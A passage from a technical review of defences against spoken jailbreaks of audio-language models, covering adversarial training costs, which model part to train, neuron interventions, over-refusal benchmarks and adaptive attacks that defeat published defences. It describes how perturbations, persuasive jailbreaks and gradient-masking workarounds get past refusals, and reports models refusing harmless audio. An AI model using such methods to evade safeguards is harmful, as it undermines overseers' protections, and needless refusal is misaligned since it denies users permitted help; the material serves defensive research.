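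These results show that refusal can generalize beyond the training examples, but they don't show that training on perturbations would produce it, because the guard was trained on harmful dialogues, where the harm lies in the meaning of the request. Its false alarm rate of 0% comes from 400 harmless recordings that match the overlap tests. Yang and colleagues report no such rate for harmless dialogues, so the guard might refuse ordinary questions about a conversation. The overall attack success rate is also uncertain, since the paper's abstract gives 20%, its results table gives 11.3%, and weighting the separate results by the number of tests gives about 9%.

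Even successful refusal training may cover only the wordings that developers know about. Shen and colleagues' fictional framings scored only 0.06 when Chen and colleagues retested them on a 2025 version of GPT-4o-audio. Different questions and scoring prevent a direct comparison with the earlier 77.8%, but the old framings had evidently become weak. Persuasive jailbreaks read aloud to the same model scored 0.74.

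Some of this training could take place in text. Chen and colleagues point out that their bound also works in the defender's favour. If the model answers written jailbreaks unsafely with probability at most $\varepsilon$, then for the spoken versions

$$P_{\text{audio}}(\text{unsafe}) \le \varepsilon + \sqrt{\delta/2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and the divergence of 0.02 estimated for PAP on Qwen2.5-Omni, the limit would be 15%. Chen and colleagues did not test this with a trained defence, and they note that an attack on the signal could increase the divergence between the spoken and written versions. Perturbation training might help keep that divergence small, so that refusals learned in text carry over to speech, but the model would still have to learn those refusals.

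## What the training costs in transcription and audio understanding

Training a model to ignore small changes in the sound can make it worse at transcribing and understanding ordinary audio. It may get more words wrong, confuse speakers or emotions, miss background sounds, or refuse harmless requests. Studies of robust training usually report the effect on clean speech but rarely the other effects.

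### Why stability can cost accuracy

An encoder trained to give similar outputs for nearby sounds may lose small differences that matter in speech, along with the attacker's perturbation. A faint burst of noise can distinguish two consonants, and a slight change in pitch can distinguish a cheerful answer from an irritated one. In the extreme case, an encoder that gives the same output for every recording is unaffected by any perturbation but useless for transcription and audio understanding.

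Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, measured this effect on three speech encoders: wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. They start from a condition that guarantees a classifier's answer won't change under attack:

$$\|z(x+\delta)-z(x)\|_2 < m(x).$$

$z(x)$ is a summary of the encoder's output for recording $x$, and $m(x)$ is the distance from $z(x)$ to the nearest point where the classifier's answer would change. Robust training is meant to shrink the left side. If it does so by moving all outputs closer together, the right side shrinks too and the classifier benefits little.

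Mousavi and colleagues therefore added a second term to the training objective. In simplified form, with $D$ for a distance taken across the encoder's layers, they minimize

$$\max_{\delta} D\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\,h_\theta(x)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(h_\theta(x),\,h_{\text{org}}(x)\big).$$

The first term keeps the trained encoder's output $h_\theta$ stable under attack, and the second keeps its output for clean speech close to that of the original encoder, $h_{\text{org}}$. Without the second term, wav2vec 2.0's output moved even less under attack, but its clean accuracy fell by 20.8 percentage points instead of 2.1, and its accuracy under attack rose by only 13.5 points instead of 43.8.

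The training used 100 hours of unlabelled speech, with perturbations at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB. The researchers then froze each encoder and trained a small classifier on its output for each of four tasks. The table shows the results averaged over the three encoders.

| Task | Clean, original | Clean, robust encoder | Attacked, original | Attacked, robust encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 95.2% | 93.6% | 6.3% | 65.2% |
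| Speaker's intent | 95.9% | 94.7% | 3.5% | 64.8% |
| Speaker's identity | 90.8% | 87.7% | 0.7% | 37.9% |
| Emotion | 69.2% | 67.0% | 1.0% | 29.0% |

Which tasks suffered most depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as relative growth in errors. With all three encoders, scores fell by more points on identity and emotion than on keywords and intent, which would fit the idea that robust training discards fine vocal detail first. But the keyword task had few errors to begin with, and its error rate grew by about a third, compared with 7% for emotion.

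The same study applied the Robust CLIP objective to these encoders, a closer test for speech than the earlier experiments on environmental sounds. That objective lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 to 3.4 points and raised accuracy under attack by 23 to 26 points. The two-term objective did better on both measures, lowering clean accuracy by about 2 points and raising accuracy under attack by 44 to 49.

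### Do robustness and accuracy have to conflict?

Image classifiers also lose accuracy when they are trained to resist adversarial attacks. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data was 85% accurate on unaltered images, about 10 points below the best ordinary classifier.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that some tasks make such a loss of accuracy unavoidable. In their example, a classifier must choose between two classes using one reliable feature, which points to the right class 95% of the time, and many weak ones, say 10,000. Each weak feature averages 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with random variation of about 1. A single weak feature is almost worthless, but the average of all 10,000 varies by only 0.01, so it gives the right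 class 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 turns each average of 0.03 into −0.03, and the accurate classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature keeps its 95% accuracy under the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that for this task, any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack. More training data can't remove this conflict between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, because the most accurate classifier has to rely on the weak features.

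Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}.$$

Natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across a decision boundary. In the keyword results above, robust training raised the natural error from 4.8% to 6.4% and cut the measured boundary error from 88.9% to 28.4%. That exchange is worthwhile only for someone who expects attacks.

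Some tasks don't require trading accuracy for robustness. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists if examples from different classes are always at least twice the perturbation budget apart. Their classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest example. A perturbation within the budget can't move an input more than halfway to another class, so the classification stays correct.

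Four standard image collections met this condition, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images. In CIFAR-10, the closest images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while a typical attack may change each pixel by up to 0.031. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues therefore blame the loss of accuracy on training methods, which either leave the classifier too sensitive or make it perform much better on training examples than on new ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap in performance. Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, describe similar overfitting in vision transformers and report that it often hurts clean accuracy too.

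Most recordings of different sentences are far enough apart to meet the condition, but recordings of quiet speech or of words that differ by one faint consonant may not be. Even where the condition holds, the proof shows only that a good classifier exists, not that training will find it.

### When adversarial training reduced errors

Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018), in *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, used adversarial training to improve recognition of noisy speech and did not test attacks. They computed each perturbation with a single gradient step and added it to the recognizer's input features instead of the waveform. They trained the recognizer on every batch twice, first unaltered and then perturbed, with the same correct labels.

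They also combined this with teacher-student training, in which a student model receives noisy recordings and learns partly from the outputs of a teacher model trained on clean speech. The table gives word error rates on Aurora-4, a collection of recordings of people reading newspaper text, with added noise and two kinds of microphone.

| Training | Clean | Noise | Different microphone | Noise and different microphone | Average |
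|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.21% | 6.08% | 6.41% | 18.11% | 11.05% |
| Adversarial | 3.51% | 5.84% | 5.79% | 14.75% | 9.49% |
| Teacher-student | 2.86% | 5.49% | 5.25% | 15.80% | 9.70% |
| Teacher-student, random perturbations | 3.62% | 5.69% | 5.60% | 14.89% | 9.48% |
| Teacher-student, adversarial | 3.08% | 5.42% | 4.89% | 13.09% | 8.50% |

Combining adversarial examples with teacher-student training lowered the average error by 23% relative to ordinary training, and teacher-student training alone accounted for about half of that. Random perturbations of the same size helped much less than adversarial ones. On clean speech, adding adversarial examples made the results slightly worse, both with and without a teacher. This barely affects the average because only 330 of the 4,620 test recordings are in the clean set. On recordings made in real noisy places for another collection,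 CHiME-4, adversarial training lowered the error rate from 30.55% to 28.82%.

Weak features help explain why a small perturbation can be useful. Suppose a useful feature averages 0.03 for the right class, and another feature averages 0.005 only because of a coincidence in the training data. A perturbation of 0.01 reduces the first average to 0.02, which is still useful, but makes the second negative, so the model learns to ignore the coincidence. A perturbation of 0.06 makes both negative, so the model has to give up the useful feature too.

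Adversarial training with small perturbations acts as a regularizer, discouraging the model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that it improved image classifiers trained on few examples, especially on handwritten digits. With more training data, adversarial training reduced the classifiers' accuracy, and stronger perturbations reduced it further.

Sun and colleagues tested several perturbation sizes on separate noisy recordings, so they could pick one that helped. A developer defending against a particular attack has less freedom, because the perturbation size used in training has to match what the attacker may use.

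Later evidence is mixed. In *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020), adversarial training lowered a recognizer's error rate on regular speech from 18.3% to 16.5%. But when Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper-medium on about 30 hours of Polish, the adversarially trained version made more errors on clean speech than the one trained normally. Whisper had already been trained on a huge amount of audio, so it probably benefited less from adversarial training as a regularizer. *TransferBreaker* argues that standard adversarial training can constrain a recognizer too much, because the recognizer must choose among more than 50,000 tokens at each step of a transcript while resisting every perturbation in the budget.

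### From word errors to failed requests

In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, adversarial training raised Whisper-small's word error rate on clean English from 4.75% to 5.72%. That is about one extra error in every nine requests of 12 words. If we treat the word error rate $w$ as the chance of getting each word wrong, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong word in a request is

$$1-(1-w)^{12}.$$

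This gives 44% before adversarial training and 51% after it.

Real errors tend to cluster, since a noisy moment or an unfamiliar name can cause errors in several consecutive words. If affected requests averaged three errors, only 19% of requests would have an error before the training and 23% after it, though those requests would be harder to understand. Many errors are also harmless, such as "a" for "the". If only one error in five changed the meaning, and errors were again independent, the share of requests with such an error would rise from 11% to 13%.

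Errors can also cluster by speaker. Suppose the average error rate rises by about one point, but nine tenths of the speech keeps its 4.75% rate and the whole increase comes from the remaining tenth, spoken by people with one accent. Their error rate would be about 14.5%. If errors were independent, 85% of their 12-word requests would contain at least one, which could make the product nearly unusable for them.

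### Four costs and their gaps

The table compares what researchers have measured. Models that only transcribe or classify can't refuse a request, so the last column doesn't apply to them. The augmentation-based safety training proposed against Best-of-N has no row because nobody appears to have tested it.

| Training | Clean speech | Noisy or low-resource speech | Speaker, emotion or other sounds | Refusals of harmless requests |
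|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation (Pizzi and colleagues) | little change | fewer errors in noise | not reported | does not apply |
| One-step adversarial (Sun and colleagues) | errors 3.21% → 3.51% | errors 18.11% → 14.75% in the hardest set | not reported | does not apply |
| Adversarial, Whisper-small (*Beyond Waveform Robustness*) | errors 4.75% → 5.72% | not reported | not reported | does not apply |
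| Adversarial, Whisper-medium (*TransferBreaker*) | not reported for English | Polish errors 12.9%, against 9.6% with ordinary fine-tuning | not reported | does not apply |
| Stable speech encoders (Mousavi and colleagues) | not reported | not reported | 2 to 3 points of accuracy lost | does not apply |
| Stable sound encoder (Lu) | not reported | not reported | 6.5 points of accuracy lost | does not apply |
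| Refusal training under attack (Alexos and colleagues) | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

#### Accents and low-resource languages

No published test appears to compare a recognizer's errors by accent before and after adversarial training. For languages with little transcribed speech, performance depends heavily on the fine-tuning data. In *GhostWord* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning lowered Whisper-small's word error rate from 81.9% to 30.2% in Lithuanian, but only from 16.3% to 15.7% in English. A developer who trained an encoder for robustness only on English could worsen its Lithuanian transcription without noticing.

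*GhostWord* also tested a defence against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in training data. The defence raised another recognizer's error rate on clean English from 21.3% to 38.9%. Backdoors are a different threat from jailbreak perturbations, but the result shows that a defence can make a recognizer impractical to use.

#### Sounds, music and emotion

Researchers usually test audio understanding with question-answering benchmarks. *AuDiR* (2026) describes two of them. MMAU has 10,000 clips of speech, environmental sound and music, with questions covering 27 skills, and AIR-Bench has about 19,000 multiple-choice questions and 2,000 open-ended ones. Nobody appears to have published results for an adversarially trained speech encoder on either benchmark, or on VoiceBench, which tests voice assistants.

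The choice of encoder affects such scores. In *Competitive Audio-Language Models with Data-Efficient Single-Stage Training on Public Data* (2025), replacing the encoder of a 7-billion-parameter model with other versions of Whisper lowered its MMAU accuracy, originally 65.0%, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. One replacement lowered accuracy by 8.4 points on the speech questions but only 1.8 on music, so an overall score can obscure a large loss in one category. *MAEB* (2026) found that models with better encoders tended to score higher on MMAU, but it compared only four models.

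A small drop on MMAU would still be weak evidence that the training hadn't damaged the encoder. *AuDiR* notes that some models did almost as well when random noise replaced the audio, and that replacing the audio with written captions lowered MMAU scores by only 5.9%. Using captions lowered scores by 31.5% and 35.2% on STAR-Bench, which tests spatial and physical reasoning about sound. A developer should therefore test the original and robust encoders on questions that models can't answer without listening. For emotion and tone, *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026) points to MMSU, which tests understanding of how something is said as well as its literal content.

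#### Refusals of harmless requests

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that refusal training can teach language models to associate refusals with harmless wording that happens to appear in harmful training requests. The synthetic voices and faint noise in the Amazon experiment could have become associated with refusals in the same way.

*AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) is a suitable test for unnecessary refusals. It combines speech that seems harmful by itself with background sound that makes it innocent, such as the sounds of an emergency response. Twelve audio-language models refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of these recordings. The models that refused more of them were not necessarily safer. Qwen2-Audio had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the highest, yet the published scores imply that both refused about 83% of the harmful speech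 when it came without the background.

The benchmark doesn't describe any of the twelve models as adversarially trained, so the results are only a baseline. A model given noise-augmented refusal training could do badly on this test even if it never wrongly refused a request in a quiet recording, because the background sound in this test is the reason to answer.

### Computing the attacks

Each attack step takes a forward pass through the model to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Updating the weights on the finished perturbation takes one more of each. An adversarial training step with $K$ attack steps therefore takes about $K+1$ times as much compute as an ordinary step, or 31 times for $K=30$ and 51 times for $K=50$.

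The whole training run can take much less computation than that if only some of the data needs attacks. In the Amazon experiment, a pair of epochs contained 6,600 harmful recordings with 50 attack steps each and 160,000 helpful recordings with none. That is about 497,000 forward and backward passes, compared with 167,000 for the same recordings without attacks, so the attacks roughly tripled the computation. Shamsaie and Modarressi measured a factor of 3.4 for ten-step training, which is also well below the 11 that the simple count gives.

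A developer with several tasks can save training time by making an encoder robust once and reusing it. Mousavi and colleagues needed 18.9 hours on one consumer graphics card to make an encoder robust, plus 0.37 hours to adjust a classifier for each task. Full adversarial training took 10.7 hours per task, so reusing the encoder took less total time for two or more tasks. Full adversarial training made wav2vec 2.0 more robust, with an average accuracy under attack of 63.0% compared with 50.4% for the reusable encoder, but it lost slightly more accuracy on clean audio.

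Attacks that rebuild the speech from altered features would take more computation to train against. Liao and colleagues needed about 10 seconds per recording to generate such an attack in 50 steps. At that speed, attacking the Amazon experiment's 6,600 harmful recordings once would take about 18 hours on one graphics processor, and repeating this for 50 epochs would take over 900.

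## Encoder, connector or language model: where to train

Adversarial training takes less computation if the attack's gradients don't have to pass through the language model, but a loss computed at the encoder's output can't train the model to refuse. A developer therefore has to choose both which weights to train and where in the model to compute the loss. The table gives the usual combinations.

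| Part trained | What the loss usually measures | Attacks it can address | After a component changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | how far its output moves when the audio changes | optimized perturbations and noise | a new encoder needs the training again; a new language model needs only a new connector |
| Connector | how far its output moves, or the final answer | perturbations whose effects it can filter out | a new encoder or a new language model needs a new connector, trained again |
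| Language model | the probability of a refusal or a helpful answer | any jailbreak like those in training, including semantic ones | a new language model needs the training again; a new encoder needs a new connector and fresh safety tests |

Adversarial training can compute the loss on the full model's output but update only the encoder. *AdPO* (2025) does this for a vision-language model. It trains the image encoder with a small language model of 450 million parameters, then moves the trained encoder into much larger models. A developer could train a speech encoder the same way, so that it learns to withstand attacks aimed at the model's answers.

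The connector is the smallest of the three parts, with less than 1% of the parameters in the smaller Voxtral model, so updating it takes little memory. But if the loss depends on the final answer, every attack step still needs a gradient through the whole model. The connector also can't restore information the encoder has lost, a limit it shares with the small network that corrected UniBind's output.

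The main argument for training the encoder is that it can be reused. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) calls adversarial training for each task costly and unscalable, so it reuses one trained image encoder, as Robust CLIP does. A new connector can be fitted without changing the other parts, as in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), which trains connectors between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model. If the developer also trains the language model, its refusals need testing again, because *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) warns that even harmless training data can weaken them.

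Training the language model doesn't necessarily protect against attacks on the audio either. *Rebellion* (2025) reports that standard reasoning training taught an audio model to handle plain harmful questions but not audio jailbreaks.

### How amplification multiplies

Suppose the encoder magnifies any change in the audio at most 10 times, and the connector and language model together magnify any change in the encoder's output at most 20 times. With $E$ for the encoder and $G$ for everything after it,

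$$|G(E(x+\delta)) - G(E(x))| \le 20 \times 10 \times \|\delta\| = 200\,\|\delta\|.$$

Let $G$ be the log-probability that the model opens with "I'm sorry" minus the log-probability that it opens with "Sure". On the film question $G$ is 1.5, so "I'm sorry" is about 4.5 times as likely as "Sure". A perturbation of size 0.01 can change $G$ by up to 2, which could make "Sure" more likely. Halving either the encoder's factor to 5 or the other factor to 10 lowers the bound on the change in $G$ per unit of perturbation to 100. The same perturbation can then change $G$ by at most 1, so "I'm sorry" remains more likely.

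Now suppose the model scores "Sure" higher by 1.5 on the unaltered recording. The same bound guarantees that "Sure" will still score higher under attack. A bound on amplification only limits how far an attack can move the answer, so even a model that always complies meets it, with an amplification of zero.

The product can also be far too pessimistic, because the encoder may magnify some changes 10 times in a direction that the language model hardly responds to. Unlike the encoder-only objective, a loss on the final answer concentrates on the directions that change the answer. This is a good reason to use that loss even when training only the encoder's weights.

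### Changing activations in Qwen2-Audio

In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov and colleagues compared interventions in the encoder and the language model of Qwen2-Audio. They changed the activations of individual neurons during inference, without training any weights. In each component, they ranked neurons by how much an optimized perturbation changed their activations, then altered the most sensitive ones in one of three ways. Patching replaced a neuron's activation with the one for clean audio, pruning set it to zero, and bias addition raised it by 1.

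The test covered 246 harmful requests, each in three synthetic voices, for a total of 738 recordings. The table shows the share of attacked recordings that did not produce a harmful answer, a chat score from 1 to 10 on ordinary audio questions, and the word error rate on clean LibriSpeech speech.

| Where | Intervention | Neurons changed | Defence success | Chat score | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
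| nowhere | none | none | 20.5% | 6.77 | 2.64% |
| input audio | noise removal | none | 99.2% | 6.28 | 3.40% |
| encoder | patching | 10% | 99.86% | 6.41 | 2.86% |
| encoder | patching | 20% | 99.86% | 6.33 | 2.86% |
| encoder | pruning | 1% | 99.59% | 6.49 | not reported |
| encoder | bias addition | 0.1% | 100.0% | 5.97 | 85.93% |
| language model | patching | 5% | 96.34% | 6.80 | 3.15% |
| language model | patching | 20% | 99.05% | 6.83 | 3.66% |
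| language model | pruning | 20% | 90.38% | 5.64 | not reported |
| language model | bias addition | 20% | 97.43% | 5.83 | not reported |

Every encoder setting that Djanibekov and colleagues tested had a higher defence success rate than every language-model setting, although they write that all the interventions defend better in the language model. The gap is small for patching. At 20% of neurons, one recording out of 738 got through with the encoder patched and seven with the language model patched. Patching the language model preserved the chat score better, while patching the encoder did less harm to transcription.

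Some of the encoder's advantage isn't real protection. The scoring looked for set phrases, so it could count garbled output as safe. A model with a word error rate of 86% can no longer recognize most speech, which explains the perfect score for bias addition.

The patching results also come from two versions of the defence. To measure defence success, Djanibekov and colleagues took the replacement values from the clean recording of the same request, which a real defender wouldn't have. For the chat and transcription tests, they instead used audio cleaned by a noise-removal program.

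The experiment is only indirect evidence about where to train. It shows that correcting either part can restore the refusal when the correct values are available. A trained encoder would have to produce similar values from the perturbed audio alone, and the experiment doesn't show whether it could learn to. Pruning is the closest to changing weights, because switching off the same neurons for every recording would be equivalent to setting their outgoing weights to zero. Pruning 1% of the encoder's neurons worked better than pruning 20% of the language model's, which hints that the perturbation is easier to disrupt early in the model.

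### Connectors and language models trained on images

Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, began by training only LLaVA's connector $P$. PGD altered each image to move the connector's output, and the training then reduced the distance

$$\big\|P(E(x+\delta)) - P(E(x))\big\|_2^2.$$

Jailbreaks that display the harmful request as typed text in a picture succeeded 36% of the time before this training and 4% after. The success rate of jailbreaks that use a picture related to the request fell from 32% to 16%. With the Robust CLIP encoder and no connector training, the rates were 34% and 25%. Lu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helps more in the connector than in the encoder.

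These attacks are a poor test of that claim because neither relies on an optimized perturbation. Typed text in a picture is closer to a semantic spoken jailbreak. Nothing in the loss trains the model to refuse, so the connector may just have stopped passing on the typed words. As printed, the loss is even zero for a connector that gives the same output for every picture. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 55% to 53%, so the connector did not collapse in that way, but the paper doesn't report whether the model could still read text in images.

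The full method trains the connector and language model together to refuse perturbed images and adversarial text. It reduced the success rate of text jailbreaks built on fixed templates from 69% to 8%, compared with 64% for the Robust CLIP encoder. This difference would be expected if the attack works through its wording, and it supports training the language model against semantic spoken jailbreaks. However, the typed-picture attack succeeded 18% of the time, more often than after connector training alone.

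Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, also trained the connector and language model, with the image encoder frozen. Their training attack places freely adjustable vectors before and after a typed harmful request in the language model's input, without altering any image. It optimizes the vectors to make agreement more likely than refusal. The model then learns to refuse with those vectors in place, and to answer ordinary questions about images. Because the attack skips the encoder, each step takes less computation. *Adversary-Aware DPO* (2025) likewise describes searching among these internal vectors as more efficient than altering the image.

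The table gives attack success rates averaged over six vision-language models. For the two methods that train only the language model, Yin and colleagues reattached the original encoder and connector afterwards.

| Training | Optimized image | Adversarial text (AutoDAN) | Request typed in a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64.0% | 81.2% | 35.0% |
| language model only, R2D2 | 32.0% | 41.3% | 26.0% |
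| language model only, CAT | 19.8% | 26.0% | 18.7% |
| connector and language model | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The first two columns report white-box attacks, so these are strong results. They don't show how much training the connector itself helps, because R2D2 and CAT also use different attacks and losses.

#### What would have to hold for audio

Yin and colleagues name audio as a limitation of their method. In their image attacks, the harmful request usually arrives as clean text beside a perturbed image, so the language model can refuse based on the text and ignore the image. In a spoken jailbreak, the request and the perturbation are in the same vectors. Training would therefore have to perturb the vectors of the spoken request itself, and the model would still have to recognize the request from them.

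The adjustable vectors would also have to cover roughly the range that an attacker can produce by changing the sound. Training on a much narrower range would miss real attacks. A much wider range would force the model to withstand inputs that no recording can cause, which could make its ordinary answers worse.

Two other image studies suggest that the encoder has to be robust first. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarial instruction training of LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder produced a "completely crashed model", while the same training with an adversarially trained encoder made LLaVA more robust. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern. With ordinary CLIP, adversarial training of the connector and language model worsened results both with and without an attack.

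This seems to contradict the success of Yin and colleagues, who used ordinary encoders, but the difference in tasks probably explains it. Describing a perturbed image correctly requires information that the encoder may have lost, whereas refusing a typed request requires almost nothing from the image. Spoken requests fall between these cases. If a jailbroken model gives a relevant harmful answer, enough of the request must have reached the language model, so refusal training can use that information even when the encoder is fragile. Answering a perturbed harmless question correctly, however, may depend on every word. Training only the language model could therefore make an audio-language model safer but no more useful under attack.

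### Training all the parts together

Joint training can teach the encoder to reduce the effect of perturbations and the language model to refuse both the perturbed requests that still get through and semantic jailbreaks. In the amplification example, halving both factors lowers the bound from 200 to 50. Reaching 50 through the encoder alone would require cutting its factor from 10 to 2.5, which might reduce transcription accuracy more than halving it would.

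The first objection to joint training is the amount of computation it needs. According to Wang and colleagues, adversarial training often adds 5 to 10 times the computation of ordinary training, and joint training can't reduce this by leaving out the language model, as encoder-only training does.

The losses can also conflict. A stability loss trains the encoder to represent "How does the film end?" the same way with and without a hiss. A refusal loss could train it to treat the hiss as a signal to refuse, the shortcut that the Amazon experiment didn't rule out, which would make the encoder unsuitable for other products. In image work, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) found that adversarially training CLIP's text encoder along with its image encoder significantly worsened the results, as did training all of its modules. It attributes this to unnecessary distortion of the text encoder,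 which never receives the perturbed images.

Lu and colleagues try to balance the losses by weighting each in proportion to its recent average. If the ordinary loss averages 1.5 and the adversarial loss 0.5, their weights are 75% and 25%, so training concentrates on whichever task is going worse. Their tests on Bunny, a smaller vision-language model, show no clear benefit. The average attack success rate was 6% without the balancing, and 2% and 7% in two versions that trained on both image and text attacks.

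The same tests show how hard it is to attribute a result to one part of the model. Leaving out the connector step gave a 32% success rate for requests typed in a picture, but two versions that differed only in the number of attack iterations had rates of 0% and 23%. The 32% rate is therefore weak evidence for training the connector.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained different parts of one audio-language model with the same attack and data and compared the results. Malik and colleagues analyse which of the two stages of building LLaVA is better for adversarial training, but the inputs are images, and both stages train the connector, with one also training the language model.

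For audio, researchers could make four copies of one model and train the encoder in the first, the connector in the second, the language model in the third and all three parts in the fourth. Every copy would get the same recordings, refusals, helpful answers and number of updates, with the loss computed on the final answer. Four more copies would get the same training without perturbations, to separate the effect of the perturbations from that of the refusals. Because the parts differ greatly in size, the researchers should repeat the comparison with equal numbers of trainable weights, for example with low-rank additions like those in the Amazon model.

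The experiment would then test each copy on perturbations optimized against its own weights, clean recordings of narrative jailbreaks, and harmless requests with and without noise. Moving the encoder from the jointly trained copy into the original model, with the original connector, would show how much of the protection transfers with the encoder. If most of it transfers, a developer could protect several products by training one encoder, but if almost none does, each language model would need its own training.

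## Testing a trained defence against an attacker who knows it

Developers often test an adversarially trained model with the attack they used in training, or with recordings that fooled an earlier model. A model can pass both tests and still be easy to attack, because an attacker can study the defence and look for what it misses. Researchers call an attack designed this way an adaptive attack.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences for language models with adaptive attacks. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Three of the defences train the model on examples of attacks, and the adaptive attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time against each.

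Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of perturbations also failed. Recomputing the perturbations as the model changes has given image classifiers real robustness, but only to the kinds of attack included in training. The Amazon experiment also recomputed its perturbations, so its model may hold up better than those three, but it needs the same kind of test.

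### Why an attack can fail against a weak model

An attack can fail even when the defence is weak. The tester may have computed the perturbations on another model, as Liao and colleagues did when they tested their adversarially trained Whisper models. The search may have stopped too early or begun from a poor starting point. The model's gradients may also not lead to the perturbations that work, a problem known as gradient masking.

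Suppose a defence rounds every audio sample to the nearest 0.01. Samples of 0.012 and 0.013 both become 0.01, so a change that small has no effect on the model's output. The gradient is zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. But 0.016 rounds to 0.02, and the model may be as sensitive to that difference as it was without the rounding. An attacker who ignores the rounding when computing gradients can often still find a perturbation that works.

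*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on gradient masking. Its CIFAR-10 classifier kept 47% accuracy under attack, in line with the original result.

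Adversarial training can also cause gradient masking if the attack used in training is too weak. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a model trained against a single-step attack can develop misleading gradients near its inputs, which stop that attack without removing the weakness. They therefore advise against testing a model only with the attack used to train it.

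Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

| Warning sign | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack works better than an attack with many steps | The longer search is probably stuck |
| An attack without gradients, or one replayed from another model, works better than a white-box attack | The white-box attacker could use the same recordings, so the gradients are probably misleading |
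| Random search finds successful perturbations that the gradient attack missed | Weak points exist within the budget, but the gradients don't lead to them |
| A much larger budget brings no more successes | Every perturbation allowed before is still allowed, so the search is probably failing |
| Some attacks fail even with an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace the whole input, so the attack needs improving |

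When an attack already takes many steps and gains nothing from more, the result is harder to interpret. The attack may have found almost everything it can, or it may be stuck. Trying other starting points and step sizes can help show which, as can checking whether the attack changed the loss at all.

A defence can also depend on masking without showing any of the five signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) make this point about defences that add random noise inside a network, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Even an adaptive test can be too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes successful attacks on thirteen defences whose developers had already tried their own adaptive tests.

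### Audio defences under old and adaptive attacks

Three audio studies show how much the choice of attack can change a defence's test results. Their defences alter the incoming sound and leave the model's weights unchanged, so the studies are evidence about how to test a defence but don't show how well adversarial training works.

Peri and colleagues added random noise to incoming audio to drown out any perturbation. With noise at 24 dB, attack success on one of their FLAN-T5 models fell from 90.9% to 2.5%. It rose back to 68.2% when the attacker took the noise into account and used larger steps. They limited the attack to 100 steps and note that a longer one might succeed more often.

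The defence did force the attacker to use a much louder perturbation. The average signal-to-perturbation ratio fell from 60 to 10 dB, so the perturbation's amplitude grew about 316-fold, to nearly a third of the speech amplitude. That would help if the attacker had to hide the sound from someone in the room, but not if they were uploading a file to their own account and had no reason to care how it sounds. A test should therefore report the perturbation's loudness along with the attack's success rate.

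#### Neural codecs in front of Whisper

A neural audio codec compresses sound by converting it to vectors and replacing those with the nearest entries in fixed lists, called codebooks. It then rebuilds the sound from those entries. The replacement can erase a small perturbation. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, placed three such codecs in front of Whisper's base model and measured its word error rate under untargeted attacks.

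They first attacked with ordinary PGD, computed on Whisper alone. Their first adaptive attack ran the audio through the codec at every step but computed gradients as if the codec left the sound unchanged. The ranges in the table cover the three codecs.

| Budget (change per sample) | No codec, ordinary PGD | With codec, ordinary PGD | With codec, first adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 38.46% | 8.94–11.07% | not tested |
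| 0.005 | 76.78% | plotted only | 7.03–7.10% |
| 0.01 | 82.09% | plotted only | 8.70–11.15% |
| 0.02 | 95.52% | plotted only | 16.09–24.66% |

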